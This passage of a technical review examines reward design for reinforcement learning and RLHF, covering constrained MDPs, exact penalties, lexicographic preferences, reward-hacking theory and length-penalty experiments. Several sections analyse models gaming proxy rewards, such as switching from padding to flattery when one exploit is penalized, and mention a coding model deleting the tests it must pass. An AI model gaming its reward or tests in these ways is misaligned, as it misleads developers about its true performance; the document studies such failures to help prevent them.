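In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for running the adaptive method once and then using its final multiplier as a fixed weight.

The argument concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In an MDP, a system moves between states, and its action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A constrained MDP adds more reward functions and sets a minimum for the expected total of each. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in the same state. Merging all the rewards with fixed weights produces an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy maximizes the merged reward. But the constrained problem may have no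 deterministic solution, as with the 5:1 mixture above. Even with perfect weights, therefore, policies that break the constraint can earn as much merged reward as the constrained problem's solution.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each option a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are the same whatever she does. But only choosing uniformly at random protects her if Bob changes his strategy. Similarly, a solution to the constrained problem has to remain good when the multiplier can change.

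Another awkward property of constrained problems is that the best behaviour in one situation can depend on how often other situations come up. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on the constrained one, staying on the left earns nothing, and being on the right earns 1 on both. The constrained reward must average at least zero, and only the first step counts. A system that always starts on the left must always stay there. If it starts there three quarters of the time, it may move a third of the time, and if it starts there half the time, it may always move, because the constrained reward from starts on the right offsets violations on the left. A constraint on a language model's average answer length would work similarly, and adding easy problems to the training set would allow longer answers to the hard ones.

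Szepesvári directs this argument at Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward can capture every goal. Combining the rewards into one is not enough for problems with constraints. Single-reward algorithms are still useful for these problems, because they can train the policy while another procedure keeps adjusting the weights.

The objection is probably less serious for guard terms than it sounds. Szepesvári also cites the classic result that a problem with $n$ constraints always has a solution that randomizes in at most $n$ states. With one guard and thousands of prompts, the best policy needs to randomize on at most one prompt, so a well-chosen fixed weight should pick the best response to nearly all the others, unless responses tie on many prompts. The example above exaggerates the problem by treating all the maths problems as one.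 In practice, finding the right weight is harder.

### The average over training and the final model

Adjusting the multiplier during training avoids the tie, but it can make the model alternate between policies. Suppose that, in the same example, the multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the model switches fully to the highest-scoring policy after each adjustment. The model writes long solutions for seven steps, which raises the multiplier to 0.35. That is above 1/3, so the model switches to short reasoning. The brief rate is now 0.6, slightly more than necessary, so the multiplier falls by 0.01 per step. When it reaches 0.33, the model returns to long solutions for one step and the multiplier rises to 0.38. The cycle then repeats, with five steps of short reasoning and one of long solutions.

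The average over the cycle is exactly the 5:1 mixture. But at any given step the model is either never brief or briefer than it needs to be, and a developer who stops training at the wrong step ships a model that is never brief. Most convergence guarantees for these methods apply to the average, which Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) regard as impractical in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. To use it, a developer would have to store every intermediate policy and pick one at random each time. Developers want last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the solution.

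Gradual updates do not necessarily solve this. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a simple example in which updates to $x$ raise the product $\sigma x y$ and updates to $y$ lower it, where $\sigma$ is a positive constant. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both variables take small gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 \sigma^2}$, which is always more than 1, so they spiral outwards. The policy and the multiplier can move away from their solution in the same way.

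The relative speed of the two updates also matters. In a small two-action simulation by Szepesvári, the policy settled down when the multiplier moved faster than the policy, and kept swinging between extremes when the multiplier moved more slowly. He notes that nearly all published methods that separate the two speeds make the multiplier the slower of the two.

A slow multiplier can work, however, if each multiplier has a single best policy. Lu and colleagues arrange this by adding an entropy term, which gives the policy credit for staying random and so breaks ties. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same effect. With $S_w(y)$ for the weighted sum that response $y$ earns and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy is

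$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{S_w(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the starting model in the example uses the three approaches equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. A fixed weight of about 0.51 then produces a policy with 23% long solutions, 67% short reasoning and 10% guesses. Its brief rate is 0.50 and its correct rate is 0.51. The guesses lower its correct rate by about 0.025 compared with the ideal mixture, but no other policy ties with it. Szepesvári's objection is therefore weaker for language models trained with a KL penalty than for those trained without one.

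A unique solution does not guarantee that a practical method will reach it. Li and colleagues argue that with standard methods the final model may still miss it, even with the KL penalty, because the Lagrangian remains linear in the multiplier. They correct each update using a predicted next step. Lu and colleagues instead regularise the multiplier too, pulling it slightly towards zero. In their analysis, halving the error takes roughly four times as many policy updates if the algorithm trains the policy almost to completion for each multiplier, and about eleven times as many if it makes only one policy update per multiplier, which is more convenient. These figures are upper bounds for simple policies. For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove only that the final model comes near the solution, at a distance that depends on how well the network can represent it.

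### Penalties that begin at the threshold

A fixed coefficient can enforce a threshold after all if the penalty applies only to the shortfall. In the example, the developers could maximize

$$C(\pi) - \kappa \, \max(0, \; 0.5 - B(\pi))$$

with a fixed $\kappa$. Policies that are brief at least half the time pay nothing. Moving from long solutions towards short reasoning costs 0.2 of correctness and saves $0.6\kappa$ in penalties until the brief rate reaches 0.5, after which it saves nothing more. For any $\kappa$ above 1/3 the best policy is therefore exactly the 5:1 mixture. Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. A coefficient of 1.2 works just as well as 0.4, whereas a weight of 1.2 in the ordinary sum produced guesses.

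Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) brought this idea to reinforcement learning in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called P3O that they tested on simulated robots. They prove that their penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the coefficient is at least as large as the largest multiplier. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a similar theorem for problems without local optima, but requires the coefficient to be strictly larger. The example supports the stricter condition, because with a coefficient of exactly 1/3 the long solution scores $0.7 - \frac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.533$, the same as the mixture, even though it violates the constraint.

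The penalty's sharp corner at the threshold is essential. *CSPO* (2026), which presents another method for safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties such as squares typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. In the example, a squared penalty flattens out near the threshold, so a small enough violation always increases the total reward. If the developers square the shortfall and multiply it by $\rho$, the best policy misses the target by $1/(6\rho)$. Its brief rate is 0.33 with $\rho = 1$ and 0.48 with $\rho = 10$.

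Developers using an exact penalty must still choose $\kappa$ without knowing the multiplier it has to exceed. They can't simply make it enormous, because each update relies on data from the previous policy, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to $\kappa$. But it is easier to choose a value that is large enough without being excessive than to hit the narrow range a weighted sum may require.

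### Solutions that no weight can reach

All of this assumes that the model can mix policies freely. If it can't, a weighted sum may miss good policies. For example, if short reasoning were correct at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would need a weight above 2/3 to beat the long solution and a weight below 1/2 to beat the bare guess, so no weight would select it. Developers who tried every weight would see the model switch directly from long solutions to guesses and might conclude that no intermediate policy existed.

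Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for a smooth problem, which is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x = \varepsilon$. A fixed penalty means minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$, which is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. When $c < 1$, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, which violates the limit. When $c > 1$, it is at $x = 0$, which is stricter than necessary. An adaptive multiplier with damped updates found the solution at every limit they tried. Without damping, it does not converge on this problem.

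It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They sample their responses and can in principle mix any two behaviours, which fills in the gaps between policies. In the modified example, a model that gave long solutions half the time and guessed the other half would be correct 40% of the time and brief 50% of the time, which is better than short reasoning on correctness and good enough on brevity. Optimising under the constraint would also lead to that mixture. Developers who don't want a model that guesses half its answers need a different criterion, such as the gate on correct answers, because averages of correctness and brevity can't capture that objection. However, a particular network may not be able to learn every mixture, and training may get stuck before it finds the best one.

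Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a classifier was meant to use half of its parameters. Starting from one weight that was too small and one that was too large, they needed seven complete training runs to come within a percentage point of the target. In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none brought it to 70%. With an adaptive multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid did. At 70%, the adaptive method was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight.

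The grid was coarse, and as the paper acknowledges, a finer search between the 14th and 15th weights might well have succeeded. Still, the test shows that a bad step size usually matters less than a bad weight, because the step size affects how quickly and steadily training approaches the target, while the weight determines where it ends up. The multiplier added about 5% to the computation in one experiment and under 2% in the other. These were small classification problems, though, and reinforcement learning gives much noisier estimates of whether a policy meets a constraint.

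### Limits on the average and limits on every response

The constraints so far apply to a policy's average, so they can allow very bad individual responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. Suppose a cost model gives positive scores to unsafe responses and negative scores to safe ones, and the average must not exceed zero. A model that scores −10 on one prompt and +5 on another averages −2.5. It satisfies the constraint even though half its responses are unsafe, and an adaptive multiplier would weaken the penalty on cost.

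Peng and colleagues propose replacing each cost $c(y)$ with $\max(c(y), 0)$ before averaging. Very safe responses then count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones, so the average reaches zero only when every response is acceptable. An exact penalty instead averages the costs first and then cuts off the average at the threshold, so very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

Guards on length have the same weakness. If a model's responses must average 500 tokens, it can meet the requirement with one answer of 50 tokens and another of 950. This kind of offsetting isn't possible with a guard that only records whether something happened, such as whether a response hit the length cap, because no response can score better than a pass. The guard's average is the failure rate, and the developers can decide how high a rate they will accept.

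Applying a limit to every response is much more demanding. If the example required every response to be brief, only the bare guess would qualify. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which applies an exact penalty to a language model's average safety cost, avoids limits on single responses because the worst response would dominate training and make it brittle. Peng and colleagues say a model that is safe on every response is extremely hard to find, and their method aims for safety on nearly all responses. An average is probably adequate for most guards, as long as the measure cuts off surplus good behaviour before averaging.

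### Preferences that no single reward can express

Decision theory offers a more fundamental way to compare the rules, by asking what someone's preferences must look like before a single number can represent them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this in the 1940s with four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
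- Transitivity: someone who likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, likes $p$ at least as much as $r$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if $q$ ranks between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Preferences amount to maximizing the expected value of one number if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a fifth axiom about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next, and proves that the five together are exactly what the reward hypothesis requires.

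They also show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity. Among the three policies above, with a required brief rate of 0.5, the developers prefer the bare guess to the long solution, because the long solution breaks the rule. If each of these two is mixed half and half with the bare guess, the first mixture is still all guesses, with a correct rate of 0.1. The second is half long solutions, which just satisfies the rule and has a correct rate of 0.4. The developers now prefer the second mixture, which violates independence.

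Continuity fails for three options, ranked from best to worst: the ideal 5:1 mixture, the bare guess and the long solution. The ideal mixture is exactly at the threshold, so adding even a few more long solutions breaks the rule and makes it worse than guessing. No blend of the ideal mixture and the long solution is therefore exactly as good as the bare guess.

Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that anyone who satisfies the other three axioms ranks lotteries lexicographically by a list of numbers. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to decisions made over time and identifies a simple condition, called Safety First, under which the list has exactly two numbers. The condition is that some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The first number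 then measures the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second measures everything else.

Keeping independence has practical benefits. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. With constraints, the best policy may have to be randomized and can depend on the distribution of starting states. They also compare all three rules on a robot that can reach its target by a short path through an unsafe area or by a longer safe path. The lexicographic rule takes the safe path, and a weighted sum takes the short one. A constraint gives either path, depending on how much risk it allows, and agrees with the lexicographic rule if the limit is zero.

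The theorem about single numbers covers preferences over every possible lottery, so it is easy to overstate what it means for a developer with one model and one set of tasks. In the example, any weight above 1 gives the same choice as ranking brevity first, and any weight below 1/3 gives the same choice as ranking correctness first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler, single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But if the available policies change, a weight that was large enough before may be too small.

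Strict orderings also work poorly when measurements are noisy. Two estimated failure rates are almost never exactly equal, so the task reward might never affect the ranking. Under Safety First, a model that loops once in 20,000 responses and solves nothing ranks above a model that loops once in 10,000 and solves everything. Treating rates within a set tolerance as equal fixes this, but the rule is then close to a constraint again and needs a threshold.

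### Matching the rule to the guard

A weighted sum suits something that developers are willing to trade off against other goals. Response length is a clear example when the concern is computing cost, since developers can say roughly how much an extra thousand tokens costs and how much accuracy would justify it. For soft preferences and quantities without a clear threshold, a constraint would impose a sharp cutoff that nobody believes in. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties in these cases, although they argue for constraints in general.

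If developers can name an acceptable level, a constraint is the more natural choice. They may not know how many correct answers would offset one truncated response, but they can often say that no more than 1% of responses should hit the cap. Wen and colleagues at TikTok already had limits of this kind on length and truncation, but they applied them when deciding whether to release a model and used fixed discounts in the reward. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints help accountability, because reducing a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, while raising the permitted failure rate from 1% to 3% is a visible change that others on the team can question. A model that meets the limit in training may still exceed it in use, but penalties have the same problem.

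The multiplier also provides information that a fixed weight doesn't. If it keeps growing, the model probably can't meet the limit. If it falls to zero and stays there, the limit is no longer reducing the main reward, and the guard may be unnecessary for that model.

Strict priority makes sense only for failures that no gain in performance could justify. A coding model deleting the tests it is supposed to pass might be one. Ordinary repetition and bad formatting hardly ever are, because most developers would accept one more malformed answer in ten thousand for a large improvement in accuracy. For the few guards that warrant strict priority, a gate that withholds reward from each failing response is easier to build than a full lexicographic method, although it doesn't ensure that the failure never happens.

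## Theory: whether added terms can correct a wrong reward

Comparing sums, constraints and orderings makes sense only if the main reward measures something worth having. If the main reward overrates some useless behaviour, developers can penalize that behaviour, but the reward may overrate other things too. Whether repeated patching produces a sound reward depends on how many faults there are and whether anyone finds them.

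### A patch that moves the exploit

Suppose a model has one unit of effort to split between substance, padding and flattery. The table gives invented scores for spending the whole unit on each, and the model chooses whatever scores highest.

| Reward | Substance | Padding | Flattery | Model chooses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 1 | −1 | −1 | Substance | 1 |
| Reward model alone | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Padding | −1 |
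| With a padding penalty of 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Flattery | −1 |
| With a further flattery penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Substance | 1 |

The padding penalty removes the padding but achieves nothing else, because the model flatters instead. Developers who measured only padding would conclude that the penalty had worked. Experiments have produced similar shifts in trained models.

The flattery penalty then makes substance the best choice. Patching works here because only two behaviours outscored substance and the developers found both. With twenty such behaviours, the model could keep exploiting any the developers missed.

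The sizes of the penalties also depend on each other, so a guard that passed its test can fail when developers fix something else. A padding penalty of 0.4 would have ended the padding at first by lowering its score to 1.1, just below flattery's. But once the flattery penalty was added, padding would be the best choice again.

### Rewards that never reverse the true ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much higher standard than getting the best policy right. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

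$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under each reward. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, no improvement on the proxy can ever lower the true reward.

Even the fully patched reward above fails this test. Pure flattery earns 0.7 and has a true value of −1. A mixture of 10% substance and 90% padding earns less, 0.55, but has a higher true value, −0.8. The reward would pass only if padding and flattery had equal scores below 1, which would require the padding penalty to exceed the flattery penalty by exactly 0.3.

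Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Expected reward is therefore linear in those frequencies, so each reward function has one direction of change that raises it fastest. If the directions for two rewards differ, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. A randomized policy can always make that change, because it can shift its behaviour slightly in any direction. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because both groups leave room for small shifts.

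A finite set of policies has gaps between its members. If the model could choose only pure substance, pure padding or pure flattery, the patched reward would be unhackable, because it ranks flattery above padding, which the true objective ties, but reverses none of the true objective's rankings. Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They change the true reward gradually until it would reverse the ranking of some pair of policies, and before that it must pass through a reward that ties the pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, a proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

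Language models sample their outputs, so the harsher result applies to them. But the result only classifies a reward as hackable or not. It doesn't measure how much harm a reversal does or how likely training is to find it. A reward that misranks two terrible policies counts as hackable even if training would never produce either. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Under the theorem, a patched reward can't be proven completely safe unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, but this doesn't show that patching is useless.

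They list constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximizing a reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. The example supports their objection, since a strict limit on padding would also lead the model to flatter.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward can correctly measure every attribute it includes and still cause harm by omitting others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a proxy that includes only some of those attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because lowering it frees resources for an included one.

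They illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. No attribute can fall below 0, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the others at 6 each, true utility is 16. The system can first use spare resources to raise revenue and engagement, which brings utility to about 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by reducing diversity and well-being. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy continues to rise until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

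Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it infeasible or undesirable, which tends to happen because of diminishing returns and rising costs. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Here the floor at 0 violates the second condition, so the loss is limited.

In these terms, a repetition penalty adds an attribute, freedom from repetition, to the proxy. The theorem still applies as long as the proxy omits at least one attribute that competes for the same resources.

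Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result by adapting Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's economic model, in which workers shift effort to the tasks their employer can measure. Wang and Huang assume that a trained system's effort responds partly to the measured score and partly to the true objective, and they prove that unmeasured qualities then get less effort than is ideal.

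A new guard can worsen whatever remains unmeasured and still be worth adding. Suppose three qualities matter equally, the value of each is the square root of its share of the effort, and a measured quality counts twice as much as an unmeasured one when effort is allocated. If developers measure only accuracy, it gets 67% of the effort and the other two get 17% each. If they also measure clarity, accuracy and clarity get 44% each and the remaining quality falls to 11%, but total value rises from 1.63 to 1.67, out of a possible 1.73. Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem covers any shortfall from the ideal, however small.

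A more worrying argument concerns systems that use tools. Because pairs of tools can interact, the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of these qualities that developers measure falls towards zero as tools are added.

### Updating the reward as training proceeds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a limited proxy can keep working if people change it. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the system wastes nothing, small gains in the proxy raise true utility. People can check the system regularly and choose new attributes for the proxy, as long as the world changes little between checks.

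In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so the original proxy is the right one until all four attributes reach 5, when people should stop the system. Without the no-waste assumption, the system could greatly reduce diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately.

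If the system can also hold the omitted attributes constant, the process converges to the best possible state. Each new proxy must include the most and least sensitive attributes, so that the system trades one against the other. Unlike stacking guards, this process removes attributes from the proxy as well as adding them. It also requires people to know how much every omitted attribute currently matters. The procedure helps when a reward can't include everything the developers care about, but not when they don't know what is missing.

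Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to find the missing part. They start from the observation that the true reward $r$ always equals the proxy plus some correction:

$$r = r_{\text{proxy}} + g, \quad \text{where} \quad g = r - r_{\text{proxy}}$$

In principle, a single added term $g$ can always repair a wrong reward. The method learns $g$ by training a policy on the current reward, having people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and fitting a correction to their preferences. It then repeats the process. At first, the method discourages corrections where the original proxy already agrees with people. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one, so the learned correction is in effect a guard term.

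Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a comparison of every relevant pair of behaviours. In four simulated tasks, with preferences generated from the known true reward, the method matched or beat the alternatives. But on an insulin-dosing task, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so a correction that fits the behaviour people have seen may still be wrong about behaviour that appears later.

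### Guards that change the right answer

A guard can also damage a main reward that was right to begin with. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was potential-based terms. Developers assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$, and add to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

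$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy receives this same total, so their ranking doesn't change.

Lecture slides by Toryn Klassen (2016) show the danger of terms that are not potential-based, using a bicycle that loses 1 for each step and gains 100 at its goal. If developers add a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so riding back and forth forever is better than arriving. A potential-based version also subtracts 3 for each step back, so the same two steps lose 2 in total.

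Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other added term can change the best policy on some task. In a language model the state is the text so far, so a potential-based repetition guard would have to cancel its penalties by the end of the response. A repetitive answer and a clean one would then receive the same total from the guard. The guard might speed up learning, but it couldn't correct a reward that overrates repetition. A guard that can correct that reward can also lead the model to the wrong answer elsewhere. If a song scores 1 with its chorus and 0.8 without it, a repetition penalty of 0.3 on the chorus lowers the better version's score to 0.7, below that of the worse one.

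The theorem covers every possible task, but developers train on particular ones. A penalty can't change the optimum on a task where the best response never triggers it. This is a reason to prefer narrow guards, such as Yeo and colleagues' penalty on repeated runs of 40 tokens, and length limits that vary with the prompt. A flat penalty on every token can change the optimum, because it also applies to the best response.

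### General guards against unknown faults

Penalties for padding or flattery work only after someone has noticed it. The KL penalty can work before anyone has identified a specific problem because it guards against all drift.

Suppose the model in the first example starts with 80% substance, 10% padding and 10% flattery, for a true value of 0.6. With the unpatched reward, any training under a KL penalty lowers the true value, because both exploits score higher than substance. With only the padding penalty, weakening the KL penalty first raises the true value to 0.63 as padding declines, then lowers it towards −1 as flattery takes over. With both patches, the true value rises to 1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward follows one of these three patterns as optimization gets stronger: it falls throughout, rises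 to a single peak and then falls, or rises throughout.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty offers almost no protection when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper writes the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If the model produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, its average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Errors above a million produce the same gain with only 0.001% of responses, at a divergence of 0.0003. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the model behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is light-tailed, the divergence would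 be about 10 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They searched for high-scoring nonsense and found text so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. A reward with an upper limit, such as an ordinary verifiable reward, avoids this failure completely, but it can still be wrong, as in the padding example.

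Light tails aren't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Independence probably fails in practice. In their example, true quality follows a normal distribution, and the error is large for mediocre responses but zero for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for high scores gains nothing. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) are more optimistic. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, they conclude that, in their own formal setting, dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. Padding looks more like Kwa and colleagues' example, since it can give a mediocre answer a high score.

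Laidlaw and colleagues use correlation to decide how strong a general guard should be. They require the proxy and true reward to have a positive correlation $\rho$ across the starting policy's behaviour. In place of the KL penalty, they maximize

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \sigma \sqrt{1 - \rho^2} \, \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_0)}$$

Here $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the starting policy. The occupancy measures $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ give how often the new and starting policies take each action in each state. The $\chi^2$ divergence between them grows much faster than KL when the new policy takes actions that the starting policy rarely took. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy that raises this objective above its starting value also raises the true reward.

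In the padding and flattery example, the correlation is −0.90 for the unpatched reward, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The padding penalty raises it to 0.36, and the flattery penalty to 0.96. The padding penalty seemed useless when the model simply maximized its reward, but combined with this regularizer, it leads to 85% substance and 15% flattery, with a true value of 0.70. A named guard can therefore help a general one before developers have found every exploit. Estimating the correlation is difficult in practice because developers don't have access to the true reward.

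Laidlaw and colleagues tested the regularizer in three simulators and in RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table gives median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No guard | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
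| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Both guards prevented the collapse that occurred without them. The figures overstate how well both would work in practice, because each uses whichever strength gave the highest true reward, a choice developers couldn't normally make. The guards differed most in insulin dosing, where slightly smaller doses barely change the policy's action at each step but over time push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this change, which a penalty on actions misses. For single responses from a language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only the switch from KL to $\chi^2$ matters, and the gain in RLHF was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more when language models act over many turns or use tools.

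## Experiments on length and style penalties with learned reward models

Excessive length is the unwanted behaviour that researchers have studied most in RLHF, because length is easy to measure and reward models tend to overrate it. When a learned reward model gives padded responses higher scores, developers can penalize length or correct the reward model. A verifiable reward has no learned preference for length, so length terms serve a different purpose there.

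### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 7B with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack contains votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences between conversational replies. Training lengthened the average response from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

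To separate the effect of length from other effects, "A Long Way to Go" sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The starting model's answers on Stack were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow longer.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards nothing but closeness to a target length $L$:

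$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

The length-only experiment kept the KL penalty and used a panel of OpenAI models in place of human judges. Against the starting model, the policy trained with length as its only reward won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

Length alone did not determine the judges' preferences, however. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy won 56% with 118 tokens. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policy won only 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages easy ways of writing more, such as repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive.

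### Penalizing length during training

They also tested several ways to stop the growth. Their length penalty changed the reward to

$$r(y) = R(y) + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is the recent standard deviation of the rewards. Other runs used a stronger KL penalty, left long outputs out of the updates, or rescaled the rewards. The table gives average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary RLHF. A dash marks runs in which the reward failed to rise.

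| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Length penalty | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long outputs left out | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |

The length penalty prevented learning on two of the three datasets. This is unsurprising on WebGPT, since nearly all the available reward came from length and the penalty cancelled it. Rescaling looks best on WebGPT, where its responses were about 100 tokens shorter than those from ordinary RLHF and its win rate was almost the same. But rescaling did worse on RLCD, and no method worked well on all three datasets.

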